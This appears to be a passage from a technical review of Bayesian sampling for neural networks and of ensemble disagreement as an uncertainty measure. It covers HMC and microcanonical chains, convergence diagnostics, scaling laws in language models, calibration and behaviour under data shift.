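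Statisticians raised other doubts in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for Stan, a program for Bayesian modelling. One participant objected to the R-hat threshold of 1.1, since Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01. Another noted that a weight with no effect on the predictions follows its prior. Such a weight has an R-hat near 1 wherever the chains are, so low R-hat values for most weights are weak evidence of mixing.

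Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the study, broadly agreed. He compared the posterior to a shell of finely veined marble. The shell is where the prior has most of its probability, and the veins are the networks that fit the training data. He thought large networks might be easier to sample than small ones because their loss landscapes are easier to move around in. He was surprised that the variation within chains was so close to the variation between them. But he pointed out that relabelled copies of the same network cannot explain all the poor mixing, because some predictions differed between chains too. He doubted that anyone, "including us", had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width network.

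Lucius Bushnaq later made a more basic objection in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, arguing that chains can agree in their predictions without spending the right amount of time in each basin. He suspects that the chains jumped between basins too readily and over-represented small ones, which would explain why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generalised worse than ordinary training.

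Part of this argument rests on a mistake, because the chains generalised better than ordinary training on standard test images and worse only on corrupted ones. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. A sampler whose stationary distribution is the posterior visits basins in the right proportions unless it rarely moves between them. Bushnaq is right, though, that a low R-hat shows only that the chains agree with one another. All three chains could have over-represented the same easily reached basins.

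### Chains that start from trained networks

Later methods use many short chains, each of which starts at a trained network. The microcanonical Langevin ensemble from Sommer and colleagues (2025) is built around a sampler that moves at constant speed:

dθ = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [ ∇log p(θ | D) dt / (d − 1) + η dW ]

Here u is the direction of travel, a vector of length 1, and d is the number of weights. The term dW is random noise, and η sets its strength. The factor I − uuᵀ removes the part of the gradient and noise that lies along u, so they can change the chain's direction but not its speed. The gradient keeps turning the chain towards regions of high posterior density, so the chain spends more time there.

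The exact motion conserves a quantity called energy. A computer takes finite steps, which make the energy drift. The size of the drift indicates the discretisation error, and the 50,000 warm-up steps use it to tune the sampler.

1. For 40,000 steps, adjust the step size so that the variance of the energy error follows a target that falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The initial step size is the learning rate from training. The looser target at the start lets the chain explore more before it settles.
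2. For 5,000 steps, measure how widely the weights vary, to estimate how far the chain should travel before noise has randomised its direction.
3. For another 5,000 steps, refine that distance by measuring how quickly the chain's positions become unrelated.

The 10,000 sampling steps follow the warm-up. The trained starting points reduce the initialisation error by keeping chains out of regions of very low probability. But that error also includes having the wrong share of chains in each mode, and the warm-up cannot correct this if no chain crosses between modes.

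Each step uses two gradients, so a chain always uses 120,000 gradients on the full dataset. The comparison method used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets its travel time automatically. It often used close to its limit of 1,024 gradients per sample, or about 1.1 million per chain.

The next table gives results on six regression datasets for networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. Log predictive density is measured on test data, and higher is better. The sampling times exclude the time to train the deep ensemble.

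| Dataset | Log density: deep ensemble | No-U-Turn | Microcanonical | Minutes: training | No-U-Turn | Microcanonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
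| Yacht | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Most of the improvement over the deep ensemble came from sampling itself, and the new sampler mainly reduced the computation required. On the airfoil data, the chains gave a typical test value 1.8 times the probability density that the deep ensemble did. They also reduced the typical error of the average prediction by a third, so the predictions improved as well as the uncertainty estimates.

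On two classification datasets, a single chain did about as well as a deep ensemble or better. On Ionosphere, a small dataset of radar signals, the deep ensemble had a log predictive density of −0.309, an average single chain −0.168 and the full ensemble of chains −0.167, so nearly all the improvement came from the spread around one mode. With a network of 61,706 weights on Fashion-MNIST, one chain scored −0.225, the deep ensemble −0.227 and all the chains together −0.216. For one of the three networks trained on film reviews, the chains together and the deep ensemble both scored −0.544.

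### Sampling with minibatches

Computing gradients on the full dataset requires too much computation for large problems. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) used gradients on random batches instead. The sampler already uses noise to change the chain's direction, and they hoped the randomness of the batches could replace that noise.

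They prove that it can, in the limit of tiny steps, if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Batch noise is usually much stronger for some weights than for others, which pushes the chain in a preferred direction and changes the stationary distribution.

The remedy is to keep a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient and rescale the weights so that the noise is the same size in each. This ignores correlations between the noise in different weights. It also omits a correction for how the noise changes as the chain moves, which would take too much computation.

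They measured the remaining bias on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, using the squared error in the average of θ² divided by the variance of θ². For an elongated Gaussian with correlated noise, rescaling lowered this from 0.502 to 0.055. That was still hundreds of times larger than the 0.0001 from the full-data sampler, which uses exact gradients.

Large networks can make the sampler diverge even with rescaling, as happened on a ResNet-7 with 428,000 weights. Sommer and colleagues therefore track the typical size of the energy error. If a step's error exceeds the estimated 98th percentile, the chain returns to its previous position and loses its momentum. Unusually large errors also shrink the step size by 2%, and unusually small ones raise it by 2%. The rejection rule guards against large errors, but unlike the accept-or-reject test in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, it does not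 make the sampler exact.

The savings depend on whether the samplers are compared at equal passes through the data or at equal steps. In regression tests with ten chains, the version with rescaling nearly matched the full-data sampler when both made the same number of passes, with log predictive densities of 0.221 versus 0.226 on bike sharing and 2.02 versus 2.20 on energy. When both took the same number of steps, which requires much less computation with small batches, its scores fell to 0.185 and 1.67.

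The complete method, pSMILE, also ran on networks for which the full-data version was impractical. With a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, it reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble, and a log predictive density of −0.260, compared with −0.303. An older sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size did equally well. On an image transformer with 22 million weights, pSMILE raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.3% and log predictive density from −0.986 to −0.771.

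The CIFAR-10 baseline was weak compared with Wu and Williamson's deep ensemble of four networks, which reached 96.8% accuracy. Some of the gain might therefore disappear with better ordinary training. The experiments also measured only predictions, not how closely the chains followed the posterior.

### Grouping chains by region

A single R-hat computed over many chains can't show which ones explored the same region, because it is large both when two groups of chains have mixed well in separate modes and when no chain has mixed at all. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) instead compares the chains in pairs.

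1. Run n chains from widely spread starting points.
2. Compute R-hat for every pair, which makes 28 values for eight chains.
3. Link two chains if their R-hat is below a threshold, by default 1.05.
4. Collect chains that are linked, directly or through others, into groups.

A single group of chains is consistent with mixing, though all of them may have missed the same mode. Several groups of two or more chains suggest separate modes. A chain linked to no others may have reached a mode of its own or may have failed to mix.

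Gu and colleagues prove that if each chain stays within one mode, the groups match the visited modes once the chains are long enough and the threshold is close enough to 1. Confirming M modes with at least two chains each requires at least 2M chains, so the three Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains on CIFAR-10 could have confirmed only one mode. Usually many more than 2M chains are needed. If every mode is equally likely to attract a chain, the expected number of chains, out of n, that are alone in their mode is n(1 − 1/M)^(n−1). For five modes, this is 1.3 with 10 chains and 0.3 with 20.

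They warn that the share of chains in a group is not the posterior weight of the region that group occupies. In one test, the target had two modes, each with exactly half the probability, and the eight chains split five to three. Even if each chain were equally likely to end in either mode, eight chains would split unevenly 73% of the time.

A model of how a drug spreads through the body gave the same split. Swapping one pair of its parameters with another doesn't change the predictions, and the two pairs have identical priors, so each region must hold half of the posterior. In such cases, running more chains would remove the chance variation in the split. When the modes differ, however, the share of chains in each mode would still approach the probability of reaching that mode from the starting distribution, as it does for training runs. Gu and colleagues suggest stacking the groups if the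 aim is prediction.

Because a neural network has relabelled copies, it again makes more sense to compute R-hat on its predictions than on its weights. But Laurent and colleagues found no two ResNet-18 networks with the same function, so short chains started from such networks might all appear isolated. The graph would then show little about how the posterior divides its probability.

### Whether width helps a large ensemble

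If an ensemble already covers many modes, sampling around each one may add little. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested this with images, film-review sentences and molecules. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, then fitted three approximations of the posterior around each network: SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and the same Laplace approximation reshaped by a flexible transformation to fit the posterior better. They also included SWA, which uses only the centre of the SWAG Gaussian.

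They formed 30 random ensembles of each size and ranked the five methods on test log predictive density. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Ensemble size | Plain networks | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Reshaped Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
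| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Plain networks were the worst choice for a single model but the best for an ensemble of ten or more. SWAG fell from first to third as the ensemble grew, and at sizes 10 and 20 it did worse than using its centre alone. This is likely because a single network is overconfident, so any added spread helps. An ensemble with many modes probably has enough spread already, and adding more makes its predictions too cautious. The ensembles with added spread did slightly better on data unlike the training data, but often did worse on ordinary test data.

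These results seem to conflict with the large gains from microcanonical chains. Jordahn and colleagues fitted approximations after training instead of running accurate samplers, which may explain the conflict. The studies also differ in scale. The largest gains from chains came from networks with a few hundred weights and modest datasets, where the posterior around each solution is wide. Hoffmann and Elster likewise found that width mattered mainly when data were scarce.

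Accurate sampling does not always help small networks either. Sharma and colleagues trained a small regression network, fixed most of its weights, and ran eight Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains over the weights with the largest absolute values. Sampling more weights helped at first, but the benefit levelled off. When the test data came from a gap in the range of the training data, sampling more weights eventually made predictions worse.

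*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, October 2026) tested Markov chains on a different kind of model, the prior-data fitted network. This is a transformer that learns from millions of synthetic datasets to imitate Bayesian prediction. It reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row in a single pass, without further training. The paper used the chains both as a standard for judging these networks and as a method for improving them.

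For the first, they generated realistic tables and labelled the rows with random networks that had two hidden layers of 16 units. The prior was therefore known and correct, and in that case no predictor can have a lower expected log loss than the exact posterior predictive π. If R is the expected loss of a predictor q, then

R(q) − R(π) = E[ KL(π ‖ q) ] ≥ 0

This gives a one-sided test of a sampler. If any other predictor has a lower average loss by more than chance would explain, the sampler has not reproduced the posterior predictive. Chains in earlier work on prior-data fitted networks failed this test, because the network they were used to evaluate predicted better than they did. The 24 chains per dataset that Hülskamp and colleagues ran had a slightly lower loss than the fitted network. This is good evidence that many chains can come close to exact Bayesian predictions for a small network,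 although a better predictor could still reveal an error.

For the second, they asked whether averaging over the weights of the fitted network would help. The average error of K members, measured by the divergence from the exact answer, equals the error of their averaged prediction plus the gain from averaging. For example, if the exact probability of "yes" is 0.7 and two members give 0.9 and 0.8, their average error is 0.091. Averaging their predictions reduces the error by only 0.019, to 0.072, because both members overestimate the probability. The gain is zero only if the members agree, and in their experiments separately trained networks kept disagreeing even with larger models.

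Hülskamp and colleagues tested three kinds of average on 30 real classification datasets, with either 1,000 or 10,000 labelled rows as input. Deep ensembles of four or eight networks consistently improved predictions. Variational inference and pSMILE added little. They started the pSMILE chains from the members of the deep ensemble and measured the gain over that ensemble, so they directly tested what sampling adds to trained networks. Two of the sampler's developers, Sommer and Rügamer, took part in the study, so a bias against the method is unlikely.

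## What disagreement between members measures

Ensemble members are usually thought to disagree where training data are scarce. All the members fit the same examples, so they make similar predictions near those examples. Further away, nothing forces them to agree, and their different random starts can lead to different predictions. Practitioners therefore use disagreement to choose which examples to label next, flag unfamiliar inputs and decide when a system should defer to a person. Later experiments suggested another interpretation, that members disagree where a larger network would make a different prediction.

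### Ensembles against larger networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the usual reading on image classifiers. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by

U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

which is zero when one class has all the probability. Like entropy, an ensemble's total splits into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, which on this measure is the variance of their predictions.

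If disagreement detects missing data, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones that leave the individual networks equally unsure. Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then compared ordinary test images with corrupted images and images from other collections. The members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images overall, but disagreement was almost the same for both kinds among images with the same average member uncertainty. The unfamiliar images caused more disagreement only because they made single networks less sure. In contrast, exact Bayesian inference, on a model simple enough to compute it, did give extra variance on unfamiliar inputs. All the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the results are weak evidence about entirely new kinds of object.

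The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. On every input, an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, so disagreement also measures how much ensembling improves the score. Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network improves on the same inputs as an ensemble, comparing four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network that had nearly the same overall score. Measured image by image, the ensemble's improvement over a single ResNet-18 and the wider network's improvement had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer set of similar images.

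Some of this correlation is automatic, since both improvements are over the same ResNet-18. However, comparing two ensembles of equal quality gave about the same correlation, so the larger network was roughly as similar to the ensemble as another ensemble would be. Abe and colleagues found no reason to prefer an ensemble to a suitable larger network, apart from practical ones such as compute.

### One infinitely wide model

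Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, developed a theory of this result for random-feature models. Such a model combines D random functions φ, called features, and trains only the weights θᵢ that combine them:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

It resembles a network with one hidden layer whose hidden units keep their random initial weights. If D is larger than the number of training examples N, the model is overparameterised and many choices of θ fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from θ = 0 finds the one with the smallest norm. Each ensemble member draws its own features, and all members train on the same data.

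Let the kernel k(x, x′) be the average of φ(ω, x)φ(ω, x′) over the random features. Write K for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) for the vector of values between x and the training inputs, and y for the labels. As D grows, the model approaches

h_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

The main theorem is that the average of infinitely many overparameterised models of finite width is also h_∞. To prove it, Dern and colleagues split each feature's value at the test input into two parts. One is a linear function of the feature's values at the training inputs and contributes exactly h_∞ at any width. Dern and colleagues argue that the contribution of the other part, which is uncorrelated with those values, averages to zero.

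If so, the variance among members is the expected squared difference between the predictions of a finite model and the infinitely wide one, so it measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity.

The equality is exact for Gaussian features, but not for every kind of feature the theorem covers. Suppose there is one training input, with label 1, and each feature is equally likely to have the values (1, 2) or (2, −1) at the training and test inputs. The product of the two values averages zero, so the infinitely wide model predicts 0 at the test input. A model with two such features predicts 2, 0 or −0.5, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the infinite ensemble predicts 0.375. With 100 features the discrepancy falls to about 0.005, while single models vary with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The variance among wide models is therefore still well described as the effect of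 added capacity.

### When the variance is a Bayesian quantity

For Gaussian features, Dern and colleagues give the variance in closed form:

Var[h(x)] = r²(x) × yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1)

r²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The quantity r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel k and noiseless labels. It is zero at the training inputs and usually grows with distance from them. The usual reading is therefore correct about which inputs have more uncertain predictions.

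The size of the ensemble's variance, however, depends on the labels and the width, neither of which affects the posterior variance of the Gaussian process. Doubling every label quadruples the ensemble's variance. With the same 100 training examples, increasing the width from 200 to 2,000 features divides it by 19.

For general features, even the ranking of inputs can be wrong, because a feature's value at the test input can depend on its training values without being correlated with them. Dern and colleagues construct an example with one feature and one training input, where the feature's size at the training input is proportional to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Their two test inputs have the same r², so a Gaussian process would treat them as equally uncertain. The part of the feature's test value that is uncorrelated with its training value is nonzero only when the training value is small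 at the first input, and only when it is large at the second. Fitting the label takes a larger weight when the training value is small, so the variance at the first input is 16/9 times the variance at the second.

This matters for realistic features such as ReLU features. With six training points and 200 of these features per model, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process posterior variance across the input range.

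Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on 12,000 records of California house prices. Ensembles came closer to a single large network once their members were overparameterised, and had a similar test error to one with the same total number of parameters. But two separate ensembles resembled each other more closely than either resembled a large network. The theory doesn't predict this, and Dern and colleagues suspect that large networks are less stable to train.

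The theory also assumes that the trained weights start at zero. In the linear models of Matthews and colleagues, random starting weights give exact posterior samples if they are drawn from the prior. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) calculates that if the starting weights have variance α² but the prior has variance τ², the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct posterior variance at every input. Starting weights with a tenth of the prior's standard deviation would therefore give 1% of the correct variance.

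Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. This is too strong for the linear model, where the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly at any fixed α and only the scale is arbitrary.

### Errors that all members share

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every member makes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods leave out whole sources of epistemic uncertainty. They distinguish five:

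- approximation error, the gap between the truth and the best predictor the model could represent;
- estimation bias, a systematic deviation from that best predictor, caused by limited data and regularisation such as weight penalties;
- data uncertainty, the variation between models trained on different datasets;
- procedural uncertainty, the variation between random seeds;
- distributional uncertainty, which arises when new inputs come from a different distribution.

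The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their seed, so their disagreement measures procedural uncertainty. The bootstrap of Jain and Bates also estimates data uncertainty, but neither method measures bias that all the networks share.

Suppose that the true mean at some input is 3 and the label noise has variance 0.01. Regularisation has smoothed the fitted curve too much, and five members predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. Their variance is only 0.004. Each member also estimates the noise from nearby training labels, which lie about 1 away from its own prediction. If f is the true mean, f̂ the member's prediction and σ² the true noise variance, the expected estimate is

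σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

The members therefore estimate a noise variance of about 1.01. The ensemble's total uncertainty is about right, but it attributes more than 99% of this to noise that no amount of data could remove, even though a better model would remove about 99% of it.

Total uncertainty can be wrong too where there are no nearby labels to reveal the error. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, and five networks have all learned to classify by the background. Shown a cow on sand, they give "camel" probabilities of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. Their disagreement, measured as mutual information, is only 0.003 bits. Adding more networks that classify by the background would produce the same wrong answer.

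Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a synthetic curve that oscillates rapidly where the noise is low and is smooth where the noise is high. As a reference, they trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, using 10 seeds for each dataset, and measured the total variance. The table compares this reference with a ten-member deep ensemble and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Bias is the average deviation of the ensemble's mean prediction from the true curve.

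| Training examples | Reference variance | Deep ensemble variance | Deep ensemble bias | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.147 | 2.131 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.378 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08, well below the bias.

Jiménez and colleagues consider a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty unattainable, because no method can measure its distance from an unknown truth. They recommend treating estimates as lower bounds. This recommendation fits the deep ensemble but not their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, whose variance with 100 examples was about 50 times the reference. They attribute that excess to a failure to learn the underlying function.

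A similar problem appears in graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the sensors on a road network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members converged to very similar predictions. The members still agreed when the input distribution changed and their errors grew. Ensembling improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%.

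Members can even agree on the best available prediction while much of the uncertainty is still epistemic. In an example from Young, a hidden fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and labels in region B match it 90% of the time. All the observations come from region A, where labels are fair coin flips whatever the hidden fact is. More data from A would never reveal the fact, but a few labels from B would. The epistemic uncertainty about a label in B is therefore 0.368 nats, out of a total of 0.693. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms.)

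Young trained ensembles of eight small networks to predict labels in B across many versions of this problem. The networks learned to answer 50%, the correct average, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training. This setting is closer to prior-data fitted networks, which also learn from many simulated problems, than to a deep ensemble trained on a single dataset.

### Disagreement in larger models

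*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports that in ten-member ensembles trained on MNIST digits, wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. One might expect the opposite, because a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) describes epistemic uncertainty as growing when the set of possible models grows.

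The proposed explanation is that a wide network acts like an ensemble of smaller ones and averages out the differences between them. For explicit ensembles, it is easy to prove that if one divides many networks into groups and averages within each group, the group averages become more alike as the groups grow. Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups disagreed less with each other on photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement was slightly less useful for distinguishing those photographs from familiar images.

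The evidence that a single network averages many different subnetworks is weaker. Kirsch selected ten subsets of weights from one wide network and recovered almost as much disagreement as in a trained ensemble. But the selection procedure rewarded subsets for being different, so the result shows that varied subnetworks exist, but not that the full network averages them. Kirsch accepts that the experiment does not prove the explanation. Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, arguing that these networks reach the same predictions from any starting point. But in the version that He and colleagues analysed, each trained network keeps a random part of its starting function, so some disagreement remains.

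Less disagreement does not necessarily make an ensemble worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because detection depends on whether members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. On MNIST, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from clothing. However, a fixed disagreement threshold chosen for small networks would miss more unfamiliar inputs when applied to large networks, which disagree less.

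Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared the fall in disagreement with the fall in shared error. Let L̄ be the members' average loss, L_ens the ensemble's loss, and E the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. Then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

Hülskamp and colleagues split the error of their fitted networks in the same way. The first term on the right, here called the spread, is the amount by which averaging reduces the error. The second term is the error that remains, including any error the members share.

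Across 72 comparisons of public language models and 35 settings of smaller models that predict text character by character, the spread fell as N^(−γ), where N is now the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. The remaining error fell faster in every family. In one family whose members differed only in their seeds, the fitted exponents were 0.162 for the spread and 0.240 for the remaining error. A tenfold increase in size would therefore cut the spread by 31% and the remaining error by 42%. If the spread made up 20% of the reducible loss at first, its share would rise to 23%.

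This partly answers Kirsch, since disagreement can shrink while capturing a larger share of the models' epistemic uncertainty. The size of the effect depends on E, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could only estimate. For some plausible values of E, the share grows very slowly.

They also tested whether disagreement identifies which passages a model predicts poorly. As a stand-in for the truth, they used a stronger reference model, such as a 72-billion-parameter model for the Qwen family. Among the larger public models, spread predicted the distance from the reference better than a single model's entropy did. Because the Qwen reference was a larger model, this result also fits Abe and Dern's interpretation that members disagree where more capacity would change the prediction.

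Disagreement also depends on how much training the members share. When networks shared the first half of their training, then continued on differently ordered data, a fitted curve implied about 63% less spread than between fully independent networks. Ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to one pretrained model, had a quarter to half the spread of full networks branched from the same point. Low disagreement among fine-tuned copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that their shared answer is correct. Penalizing similar predictions increased the spread but made the individual members worse by almost as much.

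Finally, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues revisited the choice between an ensemble and a larger network. Suppose that the reducible loss due to limited size is aN^(−α) and that the spread of a large ensemble is cN^(−γ). A pair of networks recovers half of that spread, so with the same training data it beats one network of twice the size when

½cN^(−γ) > aN^(−α) (1 − 2^(−α))

If α is greater than γ, the right-hand side falls faster as N grows, and the pair eventually has a lower loss than the larger network. In that case, a larger network cannot always replace an ensemble that uses the same resources, provided the fitted curves hold at larger sizes. On ordinary text, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger network, but the gap narrowed as models grew. On specialised material such as music, chess games and formal proofs, where the members disagreed more, some ensembles already had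 a lower loss.

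## How ensemble uncertainty performs in tests

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to a benchmark in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared ten-member ensembles with single networks, variational inference, dropout and temperature scaling. Dropout switches off many random subsets of a network's units in turn and averages the predictions. Temperature scaling uses validation data to adjust a trained network's confidence. The tests covered images, newsgroup posts and 37 million online advertisements, and included data shifted away from the training distribution. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the shifts were 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each.

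Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift grew, but ensembles held up best on both image datasets. Five members gave most of the benefit. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits, however, and dropout had better Brier scores than ensembles on the most heavily altered advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. These wider networks did no better than the originals under medium or strong shift. This is weak evidence that ensembles do more than add capacity, because doubling the filters gives only about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many.

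In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) scored other methods by how many independently trained networks an ensemble would need to perform equally well. On image classification, most of these methods averaged dozens of samples but only matched an ensemble of a few networks. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard", but adds that their apparent lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

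### Calibration without a posterior

Calibration is easy to improve after training. A classifier computes a score z_k for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T first:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The user picks the temperature T that maximises the log-likelihood of the validation data. Suppose a network always assigns 99% probability to one of two classes and is right 90% of the time. Setting T to 2.09 lowers every 99% to 90%, which makes the network perfectly calibrated. But the network is still a single setting of the weights, with no information about the other settings that fit the data. Good average calibration is therefore no evidence that a method has found the posterior.

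Comparisons that skip temperature scaling can also rank methods wrongly. Ashukha and colleagues averaged an ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each ImageNet test image. This lowered the log-likelihood without temperature scaling but raised it with scaling. Once every method had its best temperature, ordinary single networks matched variational inference, dropout and a Laplace approximation in most cases.

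An ensemble may need recalibration even when its members do not. The highest class probability in an averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. If the members are 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and averaging raises the accuracy to 85%, the ensemble is still at most 80% confident, so it is underconfident by at least 5 percentage points.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) describes an extremely underconfident ten-member ensemble, which classified single cells with 99% accuracy but an average confidence of only 75%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.24, compared with 0.004 for a Bayesian neural network. The paper attributes the underconfidence to disagreement among the members on cells they all classified correctly. That can't be the full explanation, because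 when all the members choose the same class, the ensemble's confidence is the average of theirs. The individual networks must already have been underconfident. On genetic sequences, the ensemble and the two methods it was compared with were all well calibrated.

### When the data shift

Temperature scaling helps much less when the new data differ from the validation data, which is when an ensemble can help most. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary images, but the calibration error rose sharply as the corruption got stronger. On the advertisements, it made the Brier score under shift worse than no adjustment did.

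McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, tested ensemble uncertainty on forecasts of El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained networks on climate model simulations to predict which of four temperature categories the Pacific would be in, up to 24 months ahead. They compared three ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks each, trained on simulated data up to 1949, 2024 and 2098. Only the last dataset included the warmer future.

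On test data from before 1950, each ensemble beat all of its members when scored over all 24 months, although the gains levelled off at 10 to 20 members. For forecasts up to three months ahead, the ensembles were more accurate than their best members but had worse log-likelihoods because they were underconfident, which temperature scaling corrected.

From about 2040 in the simulations, disagreement among the networks rose along with their errors. Both rose much more in the two ensembles that had not been trained on the future climate. But the average entropy of the individual networks, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, fell for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, so a single network's uncertainty estimate would have suggested slightly more confidence as the forecasts got worse.

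Disagreement among ensemble members indicated that the climate had changed, but it was a poor measure of how much the forecasts had worsened. It grew most for short-range forecasts, while the log-likelihood worsened relatively more at five to ten months. Forecasts that began in La Niña, the cool phase, worsened most, yet disagreement rose about equally for all starting conditions. McAfee and Barnes compared the ensembles only with their own members, so the study does not show whether a larger network or another Bayesian method would have done as well.

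Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, compared an ensemble with other methods. A turbulence closure is the part of a fluid simulation that approximates the effect of eddies too small to compute. They trained networks to imitate a closure with two inputs and three outputs, whose known formula let them calculate the error anywhere. The ensemble had 40 networks with 963 weights each. With training data from the whole input range, its typical error was 0.00046, compared with 0.00059 for one network and 0.00002 for an exact Gaussian process.

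They then ran two versions of the test in which they trained each method on only part of the input range. The table gives the root-mean-square error and the negative log-likelihood in millions. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Error, first version | Negative log-likelihood | Error, second version | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | −5.9 | 0.041 | −5.5 |
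| Dropout | 0.043 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 22,610 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | −2.8 | 0.082 | −2.0 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | −3.6 | 0.028 | −4.4 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.021 | −4.1 | 0.059 | 8.8 |

The ensemble's error was 80 to 90 times what it had been with full training data, and its uncertainty did not grow enough to match, so it was overconfident outside the training range. In the second version, it was overconfident mainly near the border. Even so, it had the best log-likelihood in both versions. In the second version, the largest errors were not at the points furthest from the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors fairly well, whereas the uncertainty of every other method grew with distance. This is a good result for ensembles, though the problem was small and had no noise.

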